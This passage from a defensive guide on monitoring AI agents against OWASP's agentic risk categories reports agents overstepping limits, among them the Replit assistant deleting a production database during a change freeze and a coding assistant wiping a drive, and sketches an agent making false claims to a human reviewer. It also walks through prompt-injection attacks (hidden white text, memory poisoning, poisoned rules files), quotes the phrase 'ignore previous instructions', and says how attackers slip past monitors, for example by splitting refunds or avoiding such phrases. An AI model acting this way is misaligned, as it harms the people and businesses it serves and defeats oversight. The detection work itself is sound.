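The guide gives no numerical thresholds for any category. This is partly unavoidable, because a vendor can't know how many memory writes are unusual for a particular customer. But the entries for ASI01 and ASI02 don't even specify a quantity to count. A team could buy the product, switch on every suggested feature and still have most of the six steps left to do. Arize also describes its evaluators for goal hijack as a way to "detect and prevent" it, but an evaluator that scores a run after it has finished can't prevent the hijack.

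Other attempts to put OWASP's advice into practice also give little detail on monitoring. *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*, by Graylog, a vendor of SIEM software (which security teams use to collect events and run detection rules), repeats the advice to watch for abnormal tool use and unusual chains of calls, again without figures. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* divides the list into 41 controls, some of which have pass-or-fail tests written for agents on Anthropic's managed platform. The controls for monitoring goal drift (ASI01) and delegated permissions (ASI03) have no test. The monitoring control for ASI02 has one, but it checks only that the audit log is complete, attributed and protected from changes, so an operator could pass it even if nobody reads the log.

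### Goal hijack (ASI01)

In a goal hijack, outside text changes what the agent is trying to do. A trace shows actions and messages but not goals, so OWASP advises operators to build a baseline that records the agent's goals along with its tool use and fixed properties. It also advises them to log activity continuously and, where feasible, to give the active goal a stable identifier and alert on any departure from that goal or the baseline. *Preventing Agent Goal Hijack in AI Agents*, by the developer Will Velida, quotes this advice and applies it to Biotrackr, his agent for querying health data.

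A baseline alone would probably miss the white-text attack. Velida suggests, for example, that an agent that typically calls one to three tools per turn should trigger an alert at ten or more. The white-text run makes only five calls. Velida also suggests comparing the topic of the response with the topic of the request, but in this run both are about refunds.

Phrase matching does no better. Bernstein's *OWASP ASI01-10 detector pack*, an open-source set of detectors, covers ASI01 by scanning for wording such as "ignore previous instructions". An attacker can avoid such wording by writing in the style of a head-office memo.

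Arize recommends one evaluator that looks for injection in user prompts and standing instructions, and another that checks whether responses stay on topic. It suggests assessing retrieved content for quality and relevance. If the parcel-tracking plug-in returned a genuine delivery status followed by an instruction to refund the order, the injection evaluator would not check it, and an evaluator that scores only relevance might pass it because the text is relevant to the complaint. The shop should run the injection check on everything the model reads, including tool results.

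A recorded goal gives the monitor something firmer to test:

```
when a run starts:
    goal_orders = orders that the visible complaint is about

when the agent calls issue_refund:
    if the order is not in goal_orders:
        alert "refund outside the complaint"   (severity: high)
```

The agent shouldn't write `goal_orders`, because it also reads the hidden text and might record the attacker's goal. The shop can give the job to a separate model that has no tools and sees only what a person would see on screen, along with the customer's order list. In the white-text run, that model would record the kettle. The monitor would then fire on the toaster and again on the coffee machine, which total £308 and don't appear in the visible email. The monitor needs the tool's arguments, plus two fields that the shop must add for the recorded goal and the visible version of the email.

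A false alarm is likely when a customer writes that "everything I bought for the new flat is faulty". The separate model may find no product to match and record an empty list, so every legitimate refund in the run would trigger the monitor. When the list is empty, the shop could ask the customer which items are broken, which would also improve service.

The monitor misses any hijack that doesn't involve refunds. For example, hidden text could tell the agent to paste its internal instructions into the reply, and the condition above wouldn't apply. The monitor also can't catch a customer who falsely claims, in an ordinary message, that all three items arrived broken. The agent's goal hasn't changed in that case, although the shop loses the same money.

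Galileo's *OWASP ASI01* lists seven variants of goal hijack and claims that most guardrails catch only the first and perhaps the second. Galileo sells monitoring, so it has an interest in that claim. But a shop that scans only customer emails would clearly miss two of the variants: instructions hidden in a tool's output and corrupted tasks that one agent passes to another.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, as the example for this category. Velida says the attack could expose confidential emails, files and chat logs. In the variant that hides instructions in an email thread, the recorded goal would be "summarise this thread", and the observable sign would be Copilot gathering material from other threads and sending it outside the organisation. An assistant may have good reason to read other messages for context, so a monitor on reading alone could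 raise frequent false alarms. Reading other threads and then sending data to an outside address, during a request for a summary, is much stronger evidence of an attack. An organisation that rents its assistant may not receive the telemetry for either step.

### Tool misuse (ASI02)

An example from the security company WorkOS shows why tool misuse is hard to spot. An agent has tools to query a database, write files and send email. A support ticket with hidden instructions leads it to fetch the customer records, write them to a file and email the file to an outsider. Each call has valid arguments, and the agent's role permits each one, so a monitor that checks one call at a time would not flag any of them.

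Some published rules for ASI02 check one call at a time. Bernstein checks whether the arguments of an ordinary tool contain shell tokens, which are pieces of operating-system commands. AgentShield, another open-source project, maps rules for destructive database commands and similar syntax to ASI02. These rules can catch an attacker who hides a command in a search box, but they would not flag a £260 refund for a real order, because it contains no suspicious syntax.

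The monitor has to compare the call with something outside it, such as the task given in the recorded goal. Lasso Security's *Introducing Intent Security* also compares behaviour with the task first, then with a historical baseline. If a user asks for a code push and the agent exports a PDF, Lasso treats the mismatch as a problem whatever the agent has done in the past. The monitor can also compare the call with the requester's rights or with the other calls in the run.

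Velida's *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's advice for ASI02, which relies mainly on rates and sequences. OWASP recommends unalterable logs of every tool call and parameter change, and continuous monitoring for unusual rates, unusual chains of calls and policy violations. Its example of a suspicious chain is a database read followed by an external transfer. But the refund agent follows the same sequence in its normal work when it looks up an order and then emails a customer. A shop that used OWASP's example unchanged as an alert rule would get an alert for almost every complaint, so the rule has to specify whose data the agent read and who received the email.

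Arize's evaluators check whether the agent chose an appropriate tool, whether the arguments were correct, whether the output was good and whether the run looped. In the white-text refunds, the agent uses the right tool for paying money back, enters accurate order numbers and amounts, and doesn't loop. An evaluator would flag the refunds only if it also had the returns policy and checked them against it. Arize's suggested dashboards plot the speed, frequency and cost of calls, which would look normal for such a run.

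Suppose the shop's returns policy lets a customer keep a broken item that cost less than £50, but requires a return for anything more expensive. The shop could then write:

```
when the agent calls issue_refund:
    if the order cost £50 or more
       and the warehouse has no return for it:
        alert "refund without a return"        (severity: high)

when a run ends:
    if the run contains more than 2 refunds:
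        alert "many refunds"                   (severity: medium)
    if the agent read customer records
       and later emailed anyone but the customer who wrote in:
        alert "possible data leak"             (severity: high)
```

In the white-text run, the coffee machine triggers the first condition and the number of refunds triggers the second. The last condition is meant for the WorkOS example. It uses "later" rather than "next" because the agent writes a file between the query and the email, so a rule that checked only adjacent calls would miss the connection.

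The shop has to set its own thresholds, but it may already have some. OWASP recommends a profile for each tool that sets its permitted scope, its maximum rate and the destinations it may send data to. The profile is a preventive measure, but if it allows two refunds per complaint, the monitor can use the same limit to catch runs in which enforcement failed. Without a profile, the shop can set the threshold by counting refunds in a few weeks of ordinary runs.

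These conditions depend on the tool calls' arguments, as the refund-above-price monitor did. Biotrackr logs only the names of the tools it calls, so Velida couldn't detect patterns such as repeated requests for the longest permitted date range. He considers logging the arguments but notes that they could reveal sensitive health information. He has reduced the need for such a monitor by making the tools reject any range longer than 365 days and return at most 50 records per page, however many the agent requests.

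A false alarm is likely when a courier loses the coffee machine, because the customer is owed a refund but has nothing to return. The shop could make an exception when the courier reports a loss, but an attacker would then have a reason to forge a loss report. A warehouse that takes two days to scan returned parcels would also cause many false alarms, because the shop could issue legitimate refunds before the returns are recorded.

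The monitor's most obvious gap is a series of small thefts. An attacker who obtains one £48 refund per email stays within every condition, and the pattern is visible only across runs. The data-leak condition has a less obvious gap, because it exempts "the customer who wrote in", who in a support queue may be the attacker. If the hidden text is an instruction to reply with the shop's customer list, the list goes to the one address that the condition exempts.

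Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a real incident involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Adversa AI, a security vendor, describes a supply-chain breach in which a single malicious prompt could have wiped infrastructure on a large scale, and says a syntax error prevented it. A vendor's article on Digitpatrox reports that the code started the assistant with options that trusted every tool and switched off the confirmation prompts. Amazon says the compromised extension didn't work during the five days it was available. Developers sometimes want the agent to delete things, so individual deletions would be ambiguous. The start-up options are a clearer sign of an attack. They would appear in an operating-system record of the command, but OpenTelemetry's conventions have no standard field for approvals or for whether someone has turned them off.

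Tool misuse doesn't require an attacker. Adversa AI describes a developer who asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache in December 2025 and lost the whole drive. It also cites the Replit case of July 2025, in which an assistant deleted a production database after the user had told it to freeze all changes. Neither request contained an injected instruction that a scanner could have found. In the Replit case, a monitor that compared actions with the task could have alerted on any call that changed data during the freeze, but the alert would have come with or after the deletion. Adversa files the Replit case under tool misuse, whereas Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of a rogue agent (ASI10), so two organisations could count the same event against different monitors.

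### Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03)

The monitor can close the gap in the data-leak condition by also checking whose records the agent read. The shop can trust an email to the customer who wrote in only if everything in it belongs to that customer. This check compares the records the agent read with the user's rights, so it needs the owner of each record the tool touched, as well as the shop's own fields for the customer and the login.

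OWASP's monitoring advice for this category mostly concerns how permissions move. *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents* (Velida) quotes OWASP as advising operators to watch for agents that gain permissions indirectly through delegation, and to flag any low-privilege agent that receives higher-privilege scopes. A scope is a named permission attached to an access token, which a program presents instead of a password. OWASP also advises watching for agents that request new scopes or use a token outside its original purpose. An operator with only one agent has no chain of agents to watch, but that agent can still obtain a manager's login or a broader token.

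Because Arize stops at tracing here, the shop has to write its own conditions:

```
when the agent calls any tool:
    if the login is not "refund-agent":
        alert "unexpected login"               (severity: high)
    if the record belongs to someone other than the
       customer who wrote in:
        alert "another customer's record"      (severity: high)

when the agent receives an access token:
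    if the token has a scope that is not on the approved list:
        alert "new permission"                 (severity: medium)
```

The condition on logins works only if the agent has its own login. Without a distinct identity for the agent, Velida writes, there is an "attribution gap" and the operator can't enforce least privilege on it. If the refund agent shares an account with the rest of the shop's software, the payment service's log shows the same name for a hijacked agent and an overnight accounting job. Velida gives his agent a separate identity in Microsoft's Entra service, whose sign-in logs mark its tokens as AI agent activity. He suggests checking those logs for new scopes, new resources and tokens obtained at odd hours. The identity service keeps these logs outside the agent's process, so an attacker who controls the process can't easily rewrite them.

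Activity at odd hours is a weak warning sign for an agent that answers email all night. The shop will have more trouble with customers who ask about a relative's order. If a man writes about a coffee machine that his wife ordered from her account, and the agent opens her order to help him, the monitor reports that the agent accessed another customer's record. Whether this is a false alarm depends on the shop's rules, since the agent may have disclosed her purchases to someone with no right to see them. The "new permission" condition will also fire whenever the shop deliberately extends the agent's access, unless someone updates the approved list first.

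These checks also assume that the shop knows who wrote the email. A sender's address can be forged, and if the shop records the customer's name from a forged address, an impostor who asks about that customer's orders passes every check. The shop's mail system has to authenticate the sender before the monitor can rely on the recorded name.

Velida's description of his caching shows another problem that monitoring can miss. Biotrackr keeps recent tool results in memory to avoid fetching them again, and all sessions share that memory. With several users, one person could receive a result fetched for another. There would be no unexpected login or new token, and the database would record no second read. The flaw is harmless in Biotrackr because it has a single user, but a company that copied the design would need a separate cache for each customer.

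Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* illustrates this category with an incident from August 2025, in which attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot integration and reached more than 700 organisations in ten days. Anyone who holds a valid token can call the service directly without running the agent. The agent's traces would then contain no evidence of the theft, and the conditions above would not trigger an alert. The evidence would be in the logs of the services that accepted the tokens. The shop can compare those logs with the agent's traces and alert on any use of the agent's token that has no matching tool call.

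### Unexpected code execution (ASI05)

Even a refund agent that never runs code has something to monitor here, as Velida argues in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents*. His own agent has no code tool either. The model writes the arguments of every tool call, and those arguments are passed to real software. If a developer builds a database query by pasting in the order number, a database command placed in that field can become part of the query. The syntax rules that missed the dishonest refunds are useful for catching such commands. Because order numbers have a strict format, the shop can go further and alert on any that contain something other than digits.

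OWASP, as quoted by Velida, advises scanning code before it runs, monitoring it while it runs, watching for signs of prompt injection, and logging all the code that the agent generates and executes. Arize's guide is more concrete for ASI05 than for the other three categories. It recommends recording the prompt that led to the code and the environment's permissions and sandbox status. It suggests alerts for code that runs outside a sandbox, has elevated privileges, or opens unusual files.

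Arize also recommends an evaluator that looks for shell commands, file operations and network calls in generated code. Suppose the shop lets its agent run short scripts to read the spreadsheets that business customers attach to their complaints. Every honest script opens a file, so the evaluator would flag them all unless the shop told it which files are normal. A record of what the script actually did makes a better basis for the condition:

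```
when the agent's account starts a program:
    if no run_script call explains it:
        alert "unexplained program"            (severity: critical)

while a script runs:
    if it runs outside the sandbox
       or opens a file outside its working folder
       or connects to the network:
        alert "script out of bounds"           (severity: critical)
```

Most of the fields come from the operating system's record, and the `run_script` span links them to the customer's email. The sandbox status should also come from outside the agent's process, since an attacker who has taken over the agent's software could keep reporting "sandboxed".

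An agent with no code tool needs a much simpler monitor. Its account should start only a few programs that the developers can list, so any other program deserves attention. False alarms will still occur, such as when a library launches a helper program to convert an attached PDF or an update renames a listed program. These usually appear soon after a release, when the developers can still remember what they changed.

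The monitor can't detect code that runs inside a program already on the list. A malicious attachment might exploit a flaw in the spreadsheet library and run its instructions in the agent's existing process. No new program starts, and if those instructions only call the payment server, the network connection looks the same as a normal refund. A script can also use only permitted programs and connections but do harm through its output, for example by misreporting a business customer's order total so that the agent refunds too much. The refund-above-price monitor might catch that, but its alert wouldn't identify the script as the cause.

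Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a remote-code-execution flaw in AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, as their example for ASI05, but they don't describe it. Whether a monitor would have caught it depends on details they leave out, such as whether the injected code started a new program and whether the operator was recording activity outside the agent's own process.

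## Monitors for risks across components, sessions, agents and people

Hidden text in a customer's email can make the refund agent save a false note in one run and pay out because of it in another run three weeks later. A monitor that checks one run at a time may find nothing wrong with either. Six of OWASP's ten categories present the same problem, because some of their signs are in other records: lists of approved software, old conversations, other agents' traces, and the decisions of the managers who approve refunds.

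To join these records, the shop needs identifiers that appear in more than one of them. A hash connects a run to the approved copy of a plug-in, a note's id connects the run that wrote it to the runs that read it, and an order number connects a manager's approval to a payment. If one system omits the identifier, the join returns nothing, and software can easily treat that empty result as a pass. In Bernstein's detector pack, a detector that doesn't receive the fields it needs reports a pass, so a caller who supplies only two fields still gets eight passing results. The shop's own monitors should report "no data" as a separate result and alert when it persists.

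### Supply chain (ASI04)

The warning sign is a component that the shop never approved, or an approved one that has changed. An agent has more components than ordinary software does. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* lists models and their weights, prompt templates, datasets, plug-ins, tool definitions, agent registries and update channels. According to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, OWASP recommends inventories that also cover MCP servers, connectors and document-retrieval systems.

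The shop's inventory (security teams call a standard version of it a bill of materials) needs the name, source, approved version and hash of each component. The agent's software records the same details whenever it loads one, and the monitor compares the two records:

```
when the agent loads a component,
or a server announces a new tool list:
    if its name and source are not in the inventory:
        alert "unknown component"              (severity: high)
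    if its hash differs from the approved hash:
        alert "changed component"              (severity: high)
    if the record contains no hash:
        alert "component not checked"          (severity: medium)
```

The comparison has to run at every load, because a tool can change after it is approved, as NHIMG's *Agentic supply chain security is now part of identity governance* explains in its summary of an article by WorkOS. The names have to match exactly. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes an MCP server under a name one character away from a popular one. An agent that finds and installs its own tools may pick the impostor, because no person checks the name. If the inventory contains `parcel-track`, the monitor reports `parcel-trak` as unknown.

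Arize advises customers to record each component's source, version and start-up settings, and to track how often the agent uses it. A jump in use can be a sign of an attack, since an attacker may rewrite a tool's description to make the agent call it more. The stricter controls that LatticeFlow derived from OWASP's list require signed prompts and tool definitions, dependencies pinned to a content hash, and automatic rejection of anything unsigned. But LatticeFlow's only automated test for this category checks whether installed packages have exact version numbers. The test would not cover a parcel-tracking server that another company hosts, because the shop never installs a package for it.

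Routine updates will cause most of the false alarms, unless whoever approves an update also changes the inventory. False alarms are harder to prevent when a server writes today's date into its tool descriptions, because the hash then changes every day. The shop can remove the date before computing the hash, which is safer than leaving out the descriptions entirely, because an attacker is most likely to hide instructions there.

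The monitor can't detect whether the approved copy was already unsafe. SC Media reports a demonstration in which Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in rules files, which steer coding assistants and are often shared by developers. The assistants followed the instructions, adding an outside script to the files they generated without mentioning it in their replies. A reviewer who approved such a file by reading it would add the poisoned file's hash to the inventory, and every later comparison would pass.

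For a hosted server, the hash also covers only what the server sends, such as its tool definitions, not the code behind them. NHIMG reports that a flaw in one hosting platform could have exposed the credentials of more than 3,000 hosted MCP servers. An intruder with those credentials might misuse the connected services without altering anything the shop can hash. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an exploit of GitHub's MCP server as their incident for ASI04, but don't say whether it changed a component or only the data that passed through one.

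Attackers can influence an agent through its data sources, memory stores and tool interfaces without compromising the infrastructure or the model's weights, according to *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026).

### Memory poisoning (ASI06)

AAIF's *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain* compares an agent's context to software, with producers, versions, trust levels and consumers. A monitor for memory needs to connect each saved note to the text that led to it and to every run that later reads it.

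Suppose the shop keeps traces for 14 days. A customer complains about a toaster on 1 June, and the email contains hidden text.

| Date | What happens | Relevant traces still stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The agent saves the note "this customer need not return goods". | The run that wrote the note |
| 15 June | The shop deletes the trace from 1 June. | None |
| 22 June | The customer reports a broken coffee machine. The agent reads the note and refunds £260 without a return. | The run that read the note |

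The "refund without a return" monitor fires on 22 June, and an investigator opens the trace, which shows that the agent read the note before issuing the refund. Even if the shop stored the id of the run that wrote the note, that run's trace is gone. Without it, the investigator can't tell whether the note came from a manager, an attacker or the agent's own mistake, and has no hidden text to search for in other customers' emails.

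The trace of the run that wrote the note survives only if the shop keeps traces for longer than the time between the write and the start of the investigation. Here the refund came 21 days after the write, so if the investigator starts two days after the refund, the shop needs to keep traces for more than 23 days. Even a longer retention period can be too short, because a note can stay in memory for years.

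Keeping the evidence with the note is cheaper. The shop can store the time, the trace id, the kind of source and the passage that led to the note, and keep them for some weeks after deleting the note. OWASP recommends an expiry period for unverified notes, which the shop could also set to 14 days or less. Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, suggests deleting his health agent's old conversations after 90 days. If traces were kept for only 14 days, a poisoned conversation could still do harm for 76 days after its trace was deleted.

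The same records support a monitor that can fire before any money moves:

```
when the agent saves a note:
    store the note id, trace id, source and passage
    if the run had read outside text
       and the note concerns refunds, returns or identity:
        alert "policy note after outside text" (severity: high)

when the agent calls issue_refund:
    if the run read a note that raised this alert
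       and nobody has confirmed the note:
        alert "refund after unverified note"   (severity: high)
```

The first condition treats a note as suspect if the agent read outside text before writing it. The agent can't reliably report which sentence in its context prompted the note, so the shop has to assume it was the least trustworthy one. Nearly every run starts with a customer's email, so the condition also depends on the note's subject, and a note such as "Prefers delivery on Tuesdays" doesn't trigger an alert.

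A manager's genuine exception would also trigger it. If a manager forwards a complaint and tells the agent that a loyal customer can keep a broken coffee machine, the resulting note looks much like the attacker's. The shop can avoid this by having managers enter exceptions in the order system, where the agent can read them but not write them.

OWASP, as Velida quotes it, recommends scanning new memories for malicious content, recording their sources and detecting suspicious updates or frequencies. It also warns against automatically feeding an agent's output back into trusted memory, which can reinforce an error each time the agent reads it. Arize also suggests recording sources, and checking whole sessions for signs of gradual poisoning. Monitoring frequency alone would not help in this example, because the attacker needs only one message and Velida's sample alert fires when a conversation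 passes 100.

OWASP also released software for this purpose, Agent Memory Guard, on June 1, 2026, according to Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*. As *Stop AI agents from being weaponized through their own memory (OWASP)* describes it, the guard compares stored entries with hashes to find tampering, scans for signs of injection and leaked secrets, and keeps snapshots so that an operator can restore an earlier state. The hashes would expose direct edits to notes in the database, but not the toaster note, because the agent wrote it through its normal route.

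Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes text planted behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a hidden instruction to remember the company behind the button as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Cloud Wars recounts a fictional example in which a finance chief clicks one of these buttons, forgets about it, and weeks later commits millions to a supplier that the assistant recommends. To connect the click to the purchase, an investigator would need records of the click, the saved memory and the later recommendation. An employer that rents the assistant may have a record of only the click, in its web logs.

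A monitor that checks only explicit memory operations would miss poisoning that never produces a suspicious write. WorkOS reports that the MINJA attack, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, poisoned agents' memories through ordinary queries, without direct access to the memory store, and had a success rate above 95%. Conversation history can also act as memory without any separate write. When a user reopens an old chat in Velida's agent, the agent's earlier answers become part of the input, including any bad advice.

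### Messages between agents (ASI07)

Suppose the shop adds a warehouse agent, which tells the refund agent when a returned parcel arrives. An impostor could send "coffee machine received in good order" for a parcel that doesn't exist. The refund agent's trace would show a normal message followed by a permitted refund, so the monitor has to compare that trace with the warehouse agent's.

A digital signature makes forgery harder. The warehouse agent's software uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the refund agent's software checks the code with a matching public key. If an attacker changes any part of the message, such as the order number, the check fails. An attacker can still copy a genuine signed message and send it again, so each message also needs its own id and a time. The schema is an agreed list of the fields a return message may contain and their formats.

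```
when the refund agent receives a return message:
    if the signature is missing or fails:
        alert "possible forgery"               (severity: high)
    if the message id has appeared before:
        alert "possible replay"                (severity: high)
    if the fields do not match the schema
       or the route is not on the approved list:
        alert "unusual message"                (severity: medium)
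    if the warehouse agent has no record of sending it:
        alert "no matching sender"             (severity: high)
```

The approved routes come from the shop's design. For example, the warehouse agent reports to the refund agent, but the marketing agent has no reason to. The last condition is useful even when the signature is valid, because someone who has stolen the warehouse agent's key can sign messages from another machine. Those messages would have no matching span in the warehouse agent's trace, unless the thief could also write false spans.

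Arize advises recording each message's sender, receiver, time, channel and signature, which covers most of these fields. It also suggests scanning messages for sensitive data and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). Resilient Cyber's summary of OWASP's recommendations includes signatures, protection against replay, and fixed protocol versions, so that an attacker can't push two agents into using an older, weaker one. LatticeFlow derives four controls from this part of the list but has no automated test for any of them.

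Networks often deliver a message twice. If the refund agent's acknowledgement gets lost, the warehouse agent sends the message again and triggers the replay alert. The refund agent's software should discard the duplicate whether it comes from a retry or an attack. The monitor can then lower the alert's severity when the copy arrives within a minute from the same sender, because an attacker who replays a message in that time gains nothing.

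If an attacker hijacks the real warehouse agent, its false messages will have valid signatures and pass all five checks. To catch them, the monitor would need evidence from outside both agents, such as the barcode scan that a worker makes when a parcel arrives. Free text is another weak point, because a correctly signed message can contain instructions for the refund agent in its "remarks" field. OWASP's launch post lists no incident for this category or the next two, so the shop has few public cases to test its conditions against.

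### Cascading failures (ASI08)

Snyk's *Cascading Failures* distinguishes ASI08 from related categories by how the original fault spreads. A forged message belongs to ASI07, and ASI08 covers its spread through other agents and systems. The sign of ASI08 is therefore a single cause with an unusual number of effects.

Suppose the shop now has several agents, and one of them receives a false recall notice for kettles. Each agent does its job correctly on the information it has:

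```
false recall notice                origin id R-17
├─ refund agent                    400 refunds, £14,000
│  └─ email agent                  400 apologies
├─ stock agent                     150 kettles written off
│  └─ purchasing agent             550 replacements ordered
└─ claims agent                    claim against the supplier
```

The diagram is a call graph, a map of which step led to which. An investigator can follow the surprisingly large order for replacements back to the write-off that led to it, and then to the notice. This only works if the shop copies the origin id into every message and action that follows from the notice. A shared trace id may not be enough, because an agent that picks up a job from a queue an hour later may start a new trace.

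```
every 10 seconds, for each origin id:
    if it has led to more than 50 refunds, orders or write-offs,
       or has reached more than 3 agents:
        alert "one cause, many effects"        (severity: critical)

when an agent sends a request:
    if the same agent has made the same request
       3 times already on the path from the origin:
        alert "loop"                           (severity: high)
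```

Each span in a trace has only one parent, so a loop between agents appears as a lengthening chain of recurring requests, not a circle. For example, the refund agent asks the stock agent about replacement kettles, the stock agent asks purchasing for a delivery date, and purchasing asks the refund agent how many customers are waiting, which leads the refund agent to ask the stock agent again. To detect the loop, the monitor has to compare the agent, tool and arguments of the requests along the chain. If the arguments include the time or a fresh id, it must ignore those fields or no two requests will match.

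Arize recommends recording the full graph so that an investigator can trace an error from its origin to its later effects. LatticeFlow reads OWASP as calling for a record of where every propagated action originated, along with quotas and human checks that stop a fault from spreading. Quotas matter because an agent can finish acting before anyone responds to an alert. If the refund agent issues two refunds a second, it finishes all 400 in 200 seconds, and a manager who reads the alert after five minutes is too late to stop any of them.

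A genuine recall produces the same graph. The shop could exempt recalls that two employees have confirmed with the manufacturer, and this exemption would be a good reason to require confirmation before the agents act. A job that regularly requests updates from a courier may also trigger the loop condition, and the shop can give such jobs a higher limit.

Both conditions depend on the origin id, but a fault can spread without one. If an agent enters a kettle's price in the product database as £350 instead of £35, other agents may read the wrong price hours later. No message connects those agents to the first one, and every step finishes successfully, so a search for error codes finds nothing. To trace the damage, the shop would have to record which run last changed each database entry, much as it does for notes in memory.

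### Human trust (ASI09)

The shop's agent has to ask a manager before it refunds more than £300. In one week, a manager receives 300 requests, approves 298 and spends a median of four seconds on each. The screen shows the customer's complaint, a photograph and the agent's 120-word explanation. At 240 words a minute, the explanation alone takes 30 seconds to read. The manager is probably clicking "approve" without reading, so an attacker who gets a false request onto that screen can expect the manager to approve it.

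The figures have other possible explanations. The agent may be forwarding only good requests. If about 1% deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would refuse three out of 300 on average, so two refusals are not evidence of carelessness. The manager may also have read the complaint earlier in another system, or may need to check only one number. Timing may start late, for example when the manager opens the final confirmation box. Or the manager may have approved fifty requests together, which would make the time per request mean little.

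The shop can test these explanations by comparing review times for small and large refunds, since a careful reviewer would usually spend longer on £900 than on £310. It can also slip in harmless test requests that a manager should refuse. A manager who catches half of such requests would approve ten in a row less than 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), so that result would be strong evidence that review had stopped working.

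The monitor joins the approval log to the payment ledger and the agent's traces:

```
every week, for each manager:
    if they approved over 98% of at least 100 requests
       and their median time was under 10 seconds:
        alert "check the review process"       (severity: medium)

when the agent issues a refund above £300:
    if no earlier approval matches the order and amount:
        alert "refund bypassed review"         (severity: critical)

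when the agent asks for approval:
    if it claims to have checked a receipt
       and the trace shows no receipt being opened:
        alert "false claim to reviewer"        (severity: high)
```

Arize's guide recommends recording the agent's suggestions beside people's decisions, but it doesn't mention approval rates or times. Its evaluator for manipulative language would probably give "I have checked the receipt" a low score, because the claim is false but plainly worded. Bernstein's ASI09 detector checks whether the claimed call appears in the audit log, but not how a person responded to the claim.

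OWASP concentrates on the approval itself. LatticeFlow's version of OWASP's advice includes several confirmation steps for irreversible actions and a plain risk summary that isn't written by the model. At the shop, the order system could supply a summary such as "£900, no return received, third refund this month". Managers should also have a way to report an agent that seems manipulative.

The approval-rate condition would unfairly flag an experienced manager who handles simple, repetitive cases. A flag is a reason to look at the process, but a poor basis for disciplining anyone. If managers learn that the limit is ten seconds, some will avoid being flagged by waiting eleven seconds before they click.

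An agent can evade the bypass condition by splitting a refund. If it owes a customer £350, it could issue two refunds of £175 and never reach the £300 limit, so the monitor should add up the refunds on each order. A convincing forgery is harder to detect, because a manager may spend two careful minutes on it and still approve it. The approval rate and review time would look normal, and if the agent did open the forged receipt, its claim would also be true. Resilient Cyber cites software developers who accept AI-written code without checking it as a sign that misplaced trust is a realistic risk.

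### Rogue agents and behavioural baselines (ASI10)

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* defines this category by how an agent behaves once it has begun to diverge, whatever the cause. An injected email or a compromised plug-in can start the divergence, but it can also happen without an attacker. Velida, in *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, lists a changed model, a bug in the agent framework and a prompt that someone accidentally changed during a release. In each case the agent keeps answering and calling tools, and he suspects he might not notice for days or weeks.

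One sign is growth in the agent's access. The ASI03 monitor reports each new permission when the agent receives it. For ASI10, the shop should compare the agent's full set of permissions, tools and credentials with the set it had at launch, because small additions can turn a refund agent into one that also edits prices and creates accounts. The identity service supplies the current set, and the shop's change requests show who approved each addition.

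The other sign is a departure from normal behaviour, and detecting it requires a baseline. Suppose the agent issues an average of 80 refunds a day during its first month, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual daily variation) of 7. A common rule is to alert at more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means more than 101 refunds in a day.

```
every day, for each agent:
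    if it holds a permission, tool or credential
       that no approved change request explains:
        alert "unexplained growth in scope"    (severity: high)
    if refunds today > 80 + 3 × 7:
        alert "unusual refund volume"          (severity: medium)
```

If the agent was already issuing five unjustified refunds a day during the month used to set the baseline, the 80 includes them, and the monitor will treat them as normal. Before accepting the baseline, the shop can have someone check a random sample of that month's refunds. If 5 in every 80 are unjustified, a sample of 50 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one, although the person still has to recognise it.

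A baseline that updates itself can later come to include bad behaviour. Suppose the monitor uses the average of the previous 30 days and keeps the margin at 21. If a drifting agent adds one extra refund every two days, its daily count stays only about eight above that moving average. After four months the agent is issuing 140 refunds a day, and the monitor has raised at most a stray alert on a busy day. With the average fixed at 80, the agent's usual daily count would pass the alert threshold of 101 after about six weeks. But a fixed baseline goes out of date when the shop grows, so the shop should keep both and have a person approve each change to the fixed one.

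It also helps to compare the agent with standards that don't come from its past behaviour, such as the returns policy, which stays the same however often the agent breaks it. OWASP recommends one such standard, a signed manifest that declares each agent's expected tools, capabilities and goals. OWASP also recommends tamper-proof logs and watchdog agents that check the behaviour of other agents. However, a watchdog that uses the same model as the refund agent may share its mistakes, so it would be a poor check on a faulty model update.

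Arize suggests an alert when a kill switch is used to shut an agent down. This is useful as a record, but it fires only after someone or something has already noticed the problem. For rogue behaviour, Velida lowers his threshold for suspicious activity to more than five tool calls per turn, but the white-text run would still fall one call short of triggering it. Bernstein compares the agent's stated intention with its planned action, but this check would miss an agent that describes a dishonest refund as honest in both.

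The refund-volume alert will go off at Christmas and when a batch of kettles is faulty. Dividing refunds by orders removes most of the seasonal effect. A new model version may also change the agent's behavior without making it worse, so the shop should keep separate figures for each version and check a fresh sample after every change.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose the Replit deletion as the incident for this category. It was a single drastic act, so weeks of daily averages would have been little help against it. Daily averages can also miss subtler failures. A speaker at OWASP LA (2025) warned that exploited AI systems tend to behave plausibly, making a slightly different recommendation or taking a slightly broader action. If the refund agent starts favouring one group of dishonest customers and refuses an equal number of honest ones, it still issues 80 refunds a day, so the average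 does not change.

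## How accurately monitors detect attacks and misbehaviour

Three figures measure how often a monitor misses attacks or wrongly flags harmless work. Recall is the share of attacks it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks.

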